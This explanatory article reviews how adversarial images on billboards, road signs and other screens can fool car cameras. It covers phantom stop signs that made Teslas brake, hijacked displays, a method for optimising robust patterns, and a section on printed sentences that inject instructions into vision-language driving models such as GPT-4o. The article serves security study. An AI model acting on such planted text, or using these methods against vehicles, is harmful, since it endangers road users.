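# Adversarial Images on Screens and the Cameras of Automated Vehicles

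## How can a picture on a screen reach a car's driving decisions?

An adversarial image is an image that someone makes or chooses so that a computer vision model draws a false conclusion from it. Such images matter on the road because cars use cameras to read speed limits, follow lane markings and spot pedestrians, and some cars brake or steer based on what those cameras record. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) reviews methods that researchers have tried, including stickers on traffic signs, projections, and beams of visible and infrared light. Adversarial images can also be shown on electronic displays, such as a digital billboard, an electronic road sign or a monitor on the back of a van. These displays give off their own light, show whatever picture their controller loads, and can change it at any moment.

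Cars sometimes misread ordinary objects even when no one is trying to fool them. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) describes a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a halt, and another that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and tried to slow down. An attacker tries to cause such an error at a chosen place and time.

The consequences of the error depend on the system using the camera. A driver assistance system warns, brakes or steers while a human driver remains responsible. An automated driving system does all the driving within stated conditions, as a robotaxi does within a mapped part of a city. On the usual engineering scale, levels 0 to 2 are assistance and levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. Nassi and colleagues, who use "driver assistance" for the whole scale, expect a deceived system to raise a false alarm at level 0 or 1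 and to brake or swerve suddenly from level 2 upwards. A false alarm changes the car's motion only if the driver acts on it. An attentive driver can also overrule a level 2 car, but a robotaxi may have nobody at the wheel.

### Legible signs and computed patterns

Some adversarial images show something a person can recognize, such as a stop sign, a pedestrian or a written instruction. When a vision system mistakes one of these pictures for the real object, the picture is called a phantom. Making a phantom requires no mathematics or knowledge of the car, because it exploits the system's ability to find things shaped like stop signs.

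An optimised pattern is made by an algorithm that starts from some image, measures how far the model's output is from the attacker's goal, and adjusts the pixels step by step to close the gap. A pattern that occupies one area of the scene, such as a billboard, is called an adversarial patch. It may look like blotches of colour to a person, and it need not resemble anything the model reports. *DeepBillboard* (2018) describes an algorithm that analyses videos of cars driving past a billboard and computes a single printable image intended to make a model predict the wrong steering angle in every frame.

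An image that a car's camera reads as a road sign need not stand out to a person. Nassi and colleagues changed one of the winning numbers in a printed lottery advertisement from 35 to 30. They fixed the print to the back of a car in a closed car park, to imitate an advertisement on a bus, and followed it in a car with a Mobileye 630 PRO, a windscreen-mounted device that warns the driver but does not control the car. The device registered a 30 km/h speed limit where a person would have seen lottery numbers.

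The two kinds of image also require different knowledge of the target. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, sorts attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* describes a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as having only limited access. For a car's camera system, white-box access means having the neural network, so the attacker can calculate how changing each pixel alters the output. A black-box attacker can show the car things and watch the dashboard or the brakes, or compute a pattern on another model and hope it works on the car too. Commercial cars are black boxes to most outsiders, which hinders optimised patterns far more than phantoms.

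Both kinds are physical attacks when shown on a screen. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025) distinguishes these from digital attacks, in which the attacker can alter the recorded image pixel by pixel. An attacker using a billboard can choose only the picture it shows, *a*. The detector in the car receives *x* = *T*(*a*, *e*), where *T* is the combined effect of the display, air, lens, sensor and image processing on the picture, and *e* is the current conditions, such as distance, angle and daylight. The attacker has little control over *T* and must cope with changes in *e* as the car moves.

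### From the display to the brakes

Suppose an advertisement on an LED billboard contains a picture of a stop sign. The picture starts as a file on a media player, the computer that feeds the billboard. The player scales the picture to fit the panel, a coarse grid of red, green and blue light-emitting diodes. Detail finer than the grid is lost, and the displayed colours and brightness depend on the panel. The panel's luminance is the strength of the light it emits towards the viewer per unit of area, measured in candela per square metre. On a sunny day, the panel also reflects daylight, which mixes with the emitted light and reduces the picture's contrast.

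The windscreen and the lens then cast a small image of the whole scene onto the sensor. The stop sign's width in that image is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. A camera whose focal length equals 1,000 pixel widths would record a sign 0.75 metres across as about 15 pixels wide at 50 metres and about 30 at 25 metres. Dirt and poor focus remove detail from the image, but optics can also add to it. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes how a scratch on a lens turns a suitable bright source into a streak, which biases the system's depth estimates.

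Each pixel of the sensor sits behind a colour filter and collects light for a set exposure time. A pixel that receives too much light reaches its maximum value, and later stages cannot recover the detail above that value. If it receives too little light, random noise obscures the signal. Many sensors expose their rows one after another (a rolling shutter), so a flickering display can leave bands across the recorded picture.

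The sensor's raw numbers are not yet a usable picture. An image signal processor makes them into one, in a sequence that *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) sets out in approximate order:

- It subtracts the black level, the value that the sensor gives in darkness.
- It replaces dead or noisy pixels, usually with values from their neighbours.
- It fills in the two colours that each pixel's filter blocked, a step called demosaicing.
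- It maps the sensor's colours onto a standard colour space with a 3×3 matrix.
- It compresses the wide range of brightness in the scene into the narrower range of an ordinary image, a step called tone mapping.

*AdaptiveISP* (2024) adds denoising, sharpening and a correction for lens shading, which is the darkening of an image towards its corners. According to *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017), modern processors can contain hundreds of proprietary stages. An outsider who wants to predict *T* for a particular car has to guess at these stages.

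This processing corrects camera faults without changing the content of the scene, so a picture of a stop sign comes out as a cleaner picture of a stop sign. It is more likely to weaken an optimised pattern, because denoising can smooth away the pattern's fine texture and colour correction can shift the hues on which its effect depends. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that demosaicing may also create artefacts, which are then present in the processed image that detectors typically use.

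The object detector comes next. This model draws a box around each candidate object in a camera frame, such as a sign or pedestrian, and gives it a label and a confidence score. The software discards candidates that score below a threshold, so the stop sign in the advertisement reaches the rest of the car's software only if it scores high enough. The detector may give little weight to an object's surroundings. Nassi and colleagues projected traffic signs onto the leaves of a tree and drove towards it at about 25 km/h, and the Mobileye 630 PRO, a warning device, registered the signs as real. It also accepted projected signs in colours that no real sign has. They do not report the number of trials and tested only this device, so the result shows that a commercial product could make this mistake, but not how many do.

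A tracker links detections from successive frames into one object and estimates its position and motion. Trackers commonly ignore an object that appears in only one frame. If a camera takes 30 frames a second and the tracker requires three detections in a row, the picture has to stay recognisable for about a tenth of a second. Many trackers also keep an object for a few frames after the detector loses it, which can prolong an error. At around this stage, some cars compare the camera's findings with radar, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) or a stored map. A flat image of a pedestrian may fail this comparison because it has no depth. A road sign is harder to check because radar cannot detect what it shows and a map may be out of date.

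The planner uses the list of tracked objects to choose a path and a speed, such as stopping at the next junction. It may ignore a stop sign that is far from the lane or in the middle of a motorway, if its designers provided for such cases. Finally, the controller converts the plan into brake pressure and steering torque. It can smooth a jerky command, but it cannot check whether the reason for braking was real.

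A system-level effect is a change in what the vehicle does, as distinct from an error in one model's output. An experiment that tests only the detector measures only the model's error, which later stages might prevent from affecting the vehicle. They do not always prevent it. Nassi and colleagues cite an earlier Ben-Gurion University experiment in which a stop sign, shown for a split second within an advertisement on a screen, made a Tesla on autopilot stop in the road.

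Modular designs keep perception, prediction and planning separate, but *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes driving systems that combine visual perception with reasoning in language. A car with such a system may have no separate tracker or planner to catch a false detection, and words on a screen may influence its decisions directly.

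### The screens a car meets

LED billboards are large and bright, show video in full colour, and stand where drivers can see them from far off. Their numbers are growing quickly in some cities. In Cairo, large billboards of all kinds increased from roughly 2,500 in 2019 to around 6,300 in 2025, and digital advertisements grew more than tenfold, according to Reuters' *Egypt's billboard boom strains eyes but raises profits* (2025). Advertising panels in bus shelters are usually LCDs, in which a layer of liquid crystal filters light from a lamp behind it. They are smaller than billboards, show finer detail, and stand at pedestrian height, so a person in an advertisement can appear in about the same place and at about the same size as someone waiting for a bus. Displays on vans, taxis and buses move with the traffic and can stay in front of the same camera for minutes.

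Electronic road signs differ from other screens because a car should obey them. If a motorway gantry showed a false speed limit, a defence that looks for advertising frames or odd surroundings would not detect it, because the sign itself is real. German federal auditors found serious security gaps at Autobahn GmbH, the state company that runs more than 13,000 kilometres of motorway, including gaps in the systems that control its variable signs. Interia's *Znaki na autostradzie mogą kłamać. Nowy raport obnażył poważny problem* reports this, citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, which obtained the confidential audit. Interia names false speed limits as a possible consequence of an attack but mentions no actual case.

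The simplest way to control a screen is to own it. Anyone can put a monitor in a window or on a vehicle, and a small screen close to the camera can fill as much of the frame as a large one far away. An attacker can also buy advertising time on someone else's billboard, but this leaves a record of the buyer's name and payment, and the operator may inspect the material. An inspector checking for indecency or false claims would have little reason to object to a lottery advertisement containing the number 30. The remaining way is to break into someone else's screen, or to misuse existing access as a technician or contractor.

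Screens are often easier to break into than they should be. Ang explains in *Cyberattacks on billboards, supermarket fridges reveal a new test of resilience* that owners connect them to the internet because remote monitoring and control save money. Manufacturers of many such devices put low cost ahead of security, and some devices can no longer be updated.

### Documented hijackings

Several intruders got to the equipment in person. After a road sign in Texas was changed to read "Zombies Ahead" in January 2009, BetaNews' *Digital road sign hacked to read, 'Zombies Ahead'* (2009) reported that such signs are usually protected by a flimsy lock and, often, a default password. In January 2023 someone reworded two roadworks signs in Hawaii on successive nights. The state transport department said that the culprits had programmed the messages manually and had not got into its central systems (Hawaii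 News Now, *After signs are hacked, state warns changing roadwork message boards is illegal*, 2023). Near Detroit in autumn 2019, two teenagers entered an unlocked equipment shed under a billboard whose media player was an ordinary laptop, and security cameras caught them (Haynes, *Hacked Billboard Had Unlocked Equipment Shed, Used Laptop As Media Player*, 2020). A physical break-in may also explain the pornography that ran for up to three and a half minutes on a roadside billboard in Brisbane in 2022, according to Wide Format Image's *Brisbane hackers target goa outdoor digital billboard*. Mumbrella reported that this was the only one of the operator's more than 70 digital billboards to be affected.

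Other intruders came in over a network. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that between late May and early June 2014, highway signs in North Carolina and two other US states displayed versions of the message "Hack by Sun Hacker". That June, the US government's response team for industrial control systems (ICS-CERT) warned that the configuration software for one make of highway sign came with a default password, which an attacker could exploit remotely to change the text. ICS-CERT's *Daktronics Vanguard Default Credentials (Update A)* (2014) relayed advice to change the password and take the signs off public internet addresses.

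Billboards had similar weaknesses. After an obscene picture appeared on one in Atlanta in May 2015, police told WABE that the evidence pointed to an outside intrusion by computer or internet (*FBI, Atlanta Police Investigating Buckhead Billboard Hack*). A security researcher had warned the operator days earlier but was turned down, according to IBTimes UK (*Hackers post pornographic image of naked man on Atlanta video billboards*). In Alabama in 2016, somebody got into the online scheduling system of at least one billboard and added a mock advertisement to the rotation (Haynes, 2016, *Billboards And Posters Hacked From Mobile To Malmo*).

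In a much wider incident on 29 October 2026, pornographic footage appeared on a billboard above a busy highway in Giza, near Cairo. According to Gulf News' *A giant billboard suddenly started playing porn, officials reveal what went wrong*, Egypt's Interior Ministry said that attackers had compromised the website of an international firm that distributes content to screens for the billboard's operator, and that the footage ran at the same time on screens in several countries. If the ministry is right, one intrusion at a supplier was enough to reach them. Eight council screens in Kluang, Malaysia, showed obscene material on the same day, according to IBTimes UK's *Advertisement Billboard Reportedly Hacked To Display Porn Video on a Highway*, which also describes a 2016 case in Jakarta where police suspected an IT analyst of using exposed login details. A screen operator in Campo Maior, Brazil,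 also confirmed an attack. A group called Leakers$ claimed responsibility and said that about two hours of automated scanning had found thousands of vulnerable systems, but Spider's Web's *Zamiast reklam wyświetlali skandaliczne filmy. Skompromitowali cyfrowe billboardy* (2026) notes that the group gave too little evidence to confirm its method.

In other cases the route is disputed or unknown. In July 2024, Egyptian police arrested a screen technician over images opposing the president on a Cairo street screen and said that he had confessed, according to AFP's *Egypt arrests technician after anti-Sisi protest* (2024). Zawia3's *Hacked Ad Screen in Egypt Criticizes Sisi* argues that he was probably not the perpetrator. Haynes's *Chicago Highway Billboards Hacked; Ads Swapped For Anti-Semitic Messages* (2024) reports that intruders replaced advertisements on several Chicago highway billboards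 with antisemitic messages in October 2024, and that the operator acknowledged the incident without explaining it. In September 2026, a roadworks sign on the 405 freeway in Los Angeles displayed the address of a pro-Iran website. California's transport department was still examining the sign's access history when the Los Angeles Times published *Traffic sign on 405 hacked to display pro-Iran website* (2026).

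Nothing suggests that any of these hijackings was aimed at vehicle cameras. The intruders showed pornography, slogans, jokes and a web address, all meant for people, and no car was reported to have reacted. However, an attack on vehicle cameras could have gone unnoticed. These hijackings came to light because motorists filmed the screens or complained, and they would have had little to film if a stop sign had flashed up for half a second in an advertisement.

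### Screen, print and projector

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* sorts physical attacks by where the interference occurs. Scene-side attacks change something the camera looks at, so they affect every vehicle that passes. Active optical attacks, such as those using projectors, add light while the camera is capturing an image. Camera-side attacks tamper with the lens. A screen has features of both scene-side and active optical attacks because it stays in place for every passing car and its controller can change the picture as a particular car approaches.

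| | Screen | Print | Projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High for a billboard; low for a monitor, or for an intruder who meets a weak password | Low | Moderate: a portable device, power, and a suitable surface |
| Reach | Every passing camera; many sites if they share a content supplier | Every passing camera; many sites if someone puts up copies | One surface close to the device, mostly in dim light |
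| Duration | A fraction of a second up to the moment the owner cuts the power | Until someone takes it down | As long as the device runs |
| Traces | Access logs, playlists, payments, security cameras | The printed object itself | None on the surface; equipment near the scene |

Projectors need dim light, because other light on the surface reduces the contrast of the projected image. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tested its patterns with a projector and 3D-printed vehicle models 18 centimetres long. The detector missed the vehicle in every test image, but the experimenters used only a small number of images and worked in near-darkness to maximise contrast. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a full-sized car at noon.

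It is debatable whether print or a screen serves an attacker better. Nassi and colleagues argue that a printing house is easier to compromise than a digital billboard because earlier research had made billboard owners aware of the danger. They offer no measurements of either, and the events of October 2026, four years later, suggest that awareness had not spread far. With print, the attacker does not need to be present while the poster is up, but the picture cannot change. The image in *DeepBillboard* had to work from every angle and distance in the approach, even as changing conditions altered how its colours looked to the camera.

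Experimental results from one medium do not always hold for another, either. A poster reflects the light around it, so it darkens at dusk with the rest of the scene. A screen emits its own light, which may saturate the camera's sensor at night, and it redraws its image many times a second. A pattern may therefore fool a detector in print but not on a digital billboard, or on the billboard but not in print.

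## Can a legible sign or sentence on a screen make a car act?

The same phantom may work on a television, on paper and in a projector's beam, because it only has to stay recognisable. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have tried all three on the Mobileye 630 PRO, and a television and a projector on a Tesla Model X. Some of these tests provide much stronger evidence than others.

### Why a detector accepts a picture

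Engineers train an object detector on road photographs in which people have boxed and named each object. Training adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its boxes and names match the human ones. In an ordinary training set, every object labelled "stop sign" is a real stop sign, and no photograph contains a picture of a stop sign labelled "ignore". Outline, edges and colours are enough to get the right answer, so training does not push the detector to learn anything else. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system, 2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues regard this as a fundamental flaw in such models rather than a coding bug that a programmer could patch.

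A single camera frame also does not measure depth directly, so a small picture nearby can look like a full-sized sign farther away. The car's movement helps expose a picture of a pedestrian, because the parts of a real street scene shift by different amounts as the car advances, while a flat picture shifts as one piece. Movement helps much less with a picture of a road sign, because real signs are also flat.

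Detectors that give little weight to surroundings can misclassify people as well as signs. Nassi and colleagues show one detector marking a person in a bus advertisement as a pedestrian. That mistake may do no harm, since a car should avoid the bus anyway, but a stop sign in the same advertisement could make the car stop when it shouldn't.

The Mobileye 630 PRO seems to rely heavily on a sign's outline. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, in *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021), projected speed limit signs onto a white screen and drove towards it at about 25 km/h. The device accepted even a black-and-white sign but rejected all seven signs with the wrong outline, including a triangle, a hexagon and a star. They also projected 21 mostly unusual limits between 0 and 200 km/h. The device ignored 15 of these and read the 5 km/h sign correctly. It misread the other five as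 more common limits: 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. The software may match anything that looks enough like a speed limit sign to a fixed list of known signs, which would explain these misreadings.

### How long the picture has to last

The Ben-Gurion team also measured how long a stop sign had to appear for the Model X to detect it. They projected 24 short videos onto a white screen two metres in front of the car, at 24 frames a second, so that each frame lasted about 42 milliseconds. The first video showed the sign for one frame in every second, the next for two consecutive frames, and so on up to a full second. Within each video, the sign appeared one frame later each time, so that the result would not depend on lucky timing. The car detected every appearance that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames.

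The design includes few trials of the longer durations. A video in which the sign lasts *k* frames contains only 25 − *k* appearances, so there are 24 for a single frame, 15 for ten frames and one for a full second. The 14 videos in which the sign lasts more than ten frames contain 105 appearances in total, if the team played each video once. These trials are decent evidence about one car two metres from a projector screen, but weak evidence about how long a sign would need to appear for a car approaching an LED billboard at speed, where the sign starts small and the display flickers.

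The Mobileye needed less time. In the projector tests, it registered signs shown for 100 milliseconds but not for less, which Nassi and colleagues attributed to the camera's frame rate. The projected sign had to be at least 16 centimetres across, and the device registered signs from roughly 5 to 16 metres away. They made 20 drives for every hour of the day and had some success at all hours, but the most in the evening and at night. In a final test, a drone carrying the projector cast a 90 km/h sign onto a building in a 30 km/h zone, and the device displayed 90 to the driver of a passing car.

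### A stop sign inside an advertisement

For the road demonstration in *Demo* (2021), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues stood a 42-inch television in the middle of a closed campus road and powered it from another car. The television played a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube, to which they had added a stop sign in the upper left corner for 500 milliseconds. A Tesla Model X with HW3, the company's newest driving computer at the time, approached on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. The car identified the stop sign and stopped in the road.

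This shows that a sign on a screen can have a system-level effect on a production car. The team published no success rate, so how often this happens is unknown. *Demo* also reports no drive towards the unaltered advertisement. One clean run of that kind would have settled whether the car was reacting to the phantom or to the television itself, which stood in its path. The phantom is the likelier cause, because a stop sign appeared on the dashboard.

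Even the duration is uncertain. *Demo* describes the 500 milliseconds as nine consecutive frames, which implies 18 frames a second. At the more usual 24 or 30, nine frames would last 375 or 300 milliseconds. The headline of the team's project page gives 125 milliseconds. Ben-Gurion University's copy of an October 2020 Wired article, *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, reports that images lasting 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla and images lasting an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds) fooled the Mobileye. The headline may have attached the Mobileye's figure to the Tesla.

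The Mobileye also issued false notifications when a screen showed it an advertisement with an added road sign. In both cases the team wanted people not to notice the sign, so they wrote an algorithm that looks for the parts of a video where viewers are least likely to see an addition. They told Wired that the method would transfer easily to a highway billboard. But a billboard is larger, farther away and off to the side, and they did not test those conditions.

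The effect was milder when they projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road. A Model X with the older HW2.5 computer, on cruise control at 18 mph (29 km/h), displayed the pedestrian as an obstacle and braked to 14 mph (23 km/h). Wired reported that the car stopped for a phantom pedestrian, but according to the team's own figures for this run, it only slowed.

Tesla replied to the researchers that Autopilot is meant for a fully attentive driver who is ready to take over. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, answered that people do not use it that way. Attention might not be enough, because the driver has to notice the unexpected braking, understand that it is a mistake and override it while the car behind closes in. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the Model S manual, describes a function that uses the forward cameras and GPS data and stops the car unless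 the driver confirms that it should continue. If the function accepted a false sign, the car would therefore stop unless the driver intervened.

### Reactions that nobody staged

In April 2021, a Tesla owner named Andy Weedman worked out that his Model 3 kept braking on a stretch of road with no stop sign because a roadside billboard showed a picture of one. The picture was part of a reminder to stop for school buses. In a video he posted, the car slows from 35 mph (56 km/h) to a full stop with Autopilot on, according to Futurism. The billboard was an unlit print, as Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* notes, and it also showed a police officer next to the sign who, at that scale, would have been about 20 feet tall.

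This is better evidence than the television demonstration in one respect, because the car made the same mistake on several drives, on an ordinary road, and nobody had designed the picture to fool it. But a printed sign stays in view throughout the approach, so the case isn't evidence that a half-second flash on a screen would work as well.

Owners have reported other misreadings, which suggests that the billboard was not an isolated case. *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light* (Schrader) reports that a Model 3 mistook red text on a petrol station's flag for a traffic light, and according to Business Insider, a truck carrying traffic lights confused another Tesla. These reports are a biased sample, because few people post videos of their car driving correctly past a billboard. One exception is a clip from May 2020 in which a Tesla follows a vehicle with a stop sign fixed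 to its rear. Tesla North's *Video Shows How Tesla Autopilot Handles a Moving Stop Sign* (2020) reports that the system distinguished this moving sign from a real one. Some check on context or motion therefore existed before the billboard case, but it did not cover a stationary sign beside the road.

An ordinary advertisement can accidentally contain something that a car reads as a road sign, so banning odd-looking adverts would not remove the problem either. In the lottery poster that Nassi and colleagues altered for the Mobileye, the device also read an unaltered 50 as a speed limit. On a road with a limit of 30, that error would encourage a driver to speed up.

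Later experiments on production cars have mostly used physical signs and addressed other questions. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested patterns that make a car miss a real sign. An attack succeeded only if the car failed to display the sign by the time the driver needed it, a stricter test than fooling a detector in single frames. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used computed images to make cars display signs that were not there. The experimenters drove production cars past each image ten times on a sunny afternoon, and in 97% of the runs the car displayed a false 5 km/h limit or children-crossing warning.

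Those experimenters moved each car away between runs because some commercial systems store a sign's location and may display the sign again without detecting it. The Ben-Gurion duration test had no such precaution, and its stop sign reappeared every second in the same place. If the Model X stored signs this way, one appearance could have made the car more likely to respond to the next. Neither later study shows whether a current Tesla would stop for a brief sign on a television, since they tested different images and recorded what the dashboard displayed, not whether the car braked.

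### Would lidar have prevented it?

Charlie Miller, who led work on autonomous vehicle security at the robotaxi company Cruise, told Wired that the attack would have failed on most truly autonomous cars. Those cars carry lidar, and changing the picture on a billboard does not change the distances lidar measures.

The Ben-Gurion team had not tested a car with lidar. Their reply was about what a car does when its sensors disagree. The Model X braked for a pedestrian made of light, which has no depth for the car's forward radar and ultrasonic sensors to measure. Ben Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" rule and acts on an obstacle that only the camera detects. Nassi argued that the opposite rule is also risky, because a car that ignores anything its other sensors fail to confirm will sometimes ignore a real hazard. Miller countered that this problem had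 been solved in cars with lidar, although the article quotes no test in support.

His objection is strong for phantom pedestrians and obstacles, which lack the depth of real ones. It is weaker for road signs, because a real stop sign is also flat. Lidar might reveal that the panel is the wrong size or is fixed to a van, but it cannot show whether a sign is official.

Jason Carr filmed Waymo robotaxis, which carry lidar, stopping when he revealed a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) dates this to 2024. When viewers objected that the cars might have been stopping for a pedestrian about to step out, he tried again from the pavement and they still stopped, according to Carscoops. CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks* describes a car setting off again once he walks away or hides the shirt.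 At night the effect was inconsistent. These are amateur videos of a printed sign on a real person, with no count of the failures, and a cautious car might wait for anyone standing at the kerb. They still make it hard to claim that lidar alone protects a car from a false sign.

Carr thought the cars had taken him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. If so, the behaviour is partly desirable, because a car should stop for such a worker. Cars also make the opposite error. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) tested a BMW that recognised fixed stop signs but failed to identify one held by a school crossing guard. In almost half of the cases, it classified the guard as a small stationary vehicle. Designers who teach cars to ignore stop signs in unusual places have to avoid making this error more common. The Ben-Gurion team's countermeasure, GhostBusters, examines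 a sign's light, surface, depth and surroundings together.

### When the sign is a sentence

A stop sign has one meaning, and a conventional detector can report it only as a member of a fixed list. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text as output, so any sentence in view of the camera might influence it. Such a model has a vision encoder *f*<sub>v</sub>, which turns an image *I* into lists of numbers, and a tokeniser *f*<sub>t</sub>, which does the same for the written instructions *p* from the car's designers. A language model *f*<sub>l</sub> processes both together and produces the answer:

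*y* = *f*<sub>l</sub>(*f*<sub>v</sub>(*I*), *f*<sub>t</sub>(*p*))

The model can read signs because both sets of numbers lie in the same mathematical space, where the typed word "stop" and a photograph of that word can end up close together. Nothing in the formula gives the designers' words authority over those on a stranger's placard. Security researchers call exploiting this gap indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's instruction arrives inside material the model was only supposed to examine.

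Even words that give no order can distort these models' output. *SCAM*, a collection of photographs containing misleading writing, lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026). In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University went further and tried to control a model's decisions. They assumed a black-box attacker who can query the model and knows its standing instructions.

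A sign that simply gives an order often fails. In one example, a sign telling the car to proceed had no effect while pedestrians were crossing, but the same word in slightly different colours worked. The method therefore searches for wording and appearance together. A language model proposes short phrases, the target model's answers show which ones work, and a search algorithm adjusts the colours. The aim is a single sign that works in as many photographs as possible, since an attacker cannot know which frame the car will use.

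The driving test used DriveLM, a system that takes six camera images, works through a series of questions about the scene and then chooses an action such as braking or turning left. Its questions were run on two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5 8B. No vehicle moved in the test, and the signs were added digitally to real street photographs. GPT-4o chose the action the attacker intended in 81.8% of cases on the photographs used to design the signs, and at almost the same rate on new photographs.

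The physical test used printed signs placed in front of a small robot car. Another robot blocked the car's way, so the correct command was to stop, but the attacker wanted the car to drive on. The success rate in both tests is the share of cases in which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The table compares this rate with how often the model gave that answer without a sign.

| Test by Burbano and colleagues | GPT-4o without sign | GPT-4o with sign | InternVL without sign | InternVL with sign |
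|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital sign in new street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Printed sign on the robot ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Printed sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

Without a sign, InternVL already chose the dangerous action in a third of the street photographs, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o chose the dangerous action less often than InternVL without a sign but followed the signs more often, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. For the baseline in the robot test, they removed the objects that carried the signs. A blank or irrelevant sign would have been a better comparison, because it would have separated the effect of the words from that of an extra object in the scene.

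GPT-4o's written reasoning suggests that the sign's words were the main cause of the wrong command. The reasoning included the robot ahead and the risk of a collision from moving forward, but then gave the sign as the reason it was safe to proceed. Unlike a detector that mistakes a picture for a stop sign, GPT-4o had identified the objects correctly, so a better detector would not have helped. Optimised patches without words were far less effective in the same team's drone tests, which is consistent with the words being the main cause.

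Text can also do harm by delaying the final decision without changing it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a scene that makes a vision-language model reason for longer. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres during each extra second of reasoning.

Burbano and colleagues mention showing a sign on a removable display, but they tested only digitally added signs and paper ones. Glare or flicker on a screen could break up thin letters, although the screen's own light could keep them readable at night. Timing may matter more for a sentence than for a stop sign. A model that answers several questions before each decision may process far fewer frames a second than a detector does, and so could miss words shown for only half a second. An attacker might have to display the sentence for much longer, which would let passers-by read it.

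The tests also did not include a production car. GPT-4o and InternVL are general-purpose models, and the team left models trained specifically for driving to future work. The researchers do not expect such training to remove the weakness unless it includes attacks of this kind. A carmaker could also limit the model to suggesting manoeuvres, with separate software that refuses to drive into an obstacle. That software would catch a case like the robot car's, where the path was blocked. A false instruction to turn into a clear side street would be harder to reject, because there would be no obstacle to detect.

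## How is a pattern optimised to mislead a camera from a billboard?

A computed pattern may work at 20 metres and fail at 15, whereas a picture of a stop sign still looks like a stop sign as a car gets closer. A pattern optimised on a single photograph often depends on slight differences between neighbouring pixels, which a small change in angle, distance or light can erase. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues solved much of this problem in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) by including such changes in the optimisation.

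### Averaging over many views

Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for a picture that works well on average across many conditions. Suppose a billboard shows picture *a*, and the network in the car receives *T*(*a*, *e*) under conditions *e*. The attacker wants the picture with the highest value of

*J*(*a*) = E<sub>*e*∼*D*</sub>[ *P*(*ŷ* | *T*(*a*, *e*)) ]

- *ŷ* is the wrong output that the attacker wants, such as "stop sign".
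- *P*(*ŷ* | *T*(*a*, *e*)) is the probability that the network gives this output for one particular view.
- *D* is the range of conditions the attacker expects, including distance, angle, daylight and camera noise, and how likely each one is.
- E is the average over conditions drawn from *D*.

There are too many possible conditions to try, so the algorithm draws a few at random. It calculates how each pixel of *a* affects the result in each condition and averages these effects, so a change that helps in one condition but does equal harm in the others cancels out. It then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the average result, draws new conditions and repeats.

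Coarse patterns work better than fine ones when the billboard is far away, because one camera pixel then covers many billboard pixels and records roughly their mean. A fine black and white checkerboard therefore turns grey, while a broad area of colour remains visible.

In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a car's camera records a billboard from three distances. The first three columns give the probability of the wrong output at each distance.

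| Picture | 60 m | 30 m | 15 m | Average | All three views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.5% |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 2% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 21% |

Picture A works best at 60 metres but worst on average. Picture C is much weaker at 60 metres, but its average is far higher because it works moderately well throughout the approach.

Picture B has a slightly higher average than C, even though it almost always fails at 15 metres. Athalye and colleagues avoid favouring pictures like B by averaging the logarithm of the probability, which heavily penalises values near zero. Maximising that average is the same as maximising the product of the three probabilities. The last column shows this product, which is clearly higher for C. If the views are independent, the product is the chance of success in all three, which matters if a car's tracker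 ignores an object until the detector has found it several times in a row.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 digital images, each under 1,000 random changes of size, angle, position, brightness and noise. On average, the network assigned the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of these views. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with computed surface patterns. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59 of 100.

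Averaging makes a pattern robust only to the conditions in *D*. For their printed objects, Athalye and colleagues had to include colour errors from the printer and noise from the camera. An attacker using an LED billboard would have to include the panel's effects on the picture. Covering a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger and more visible change to the object.

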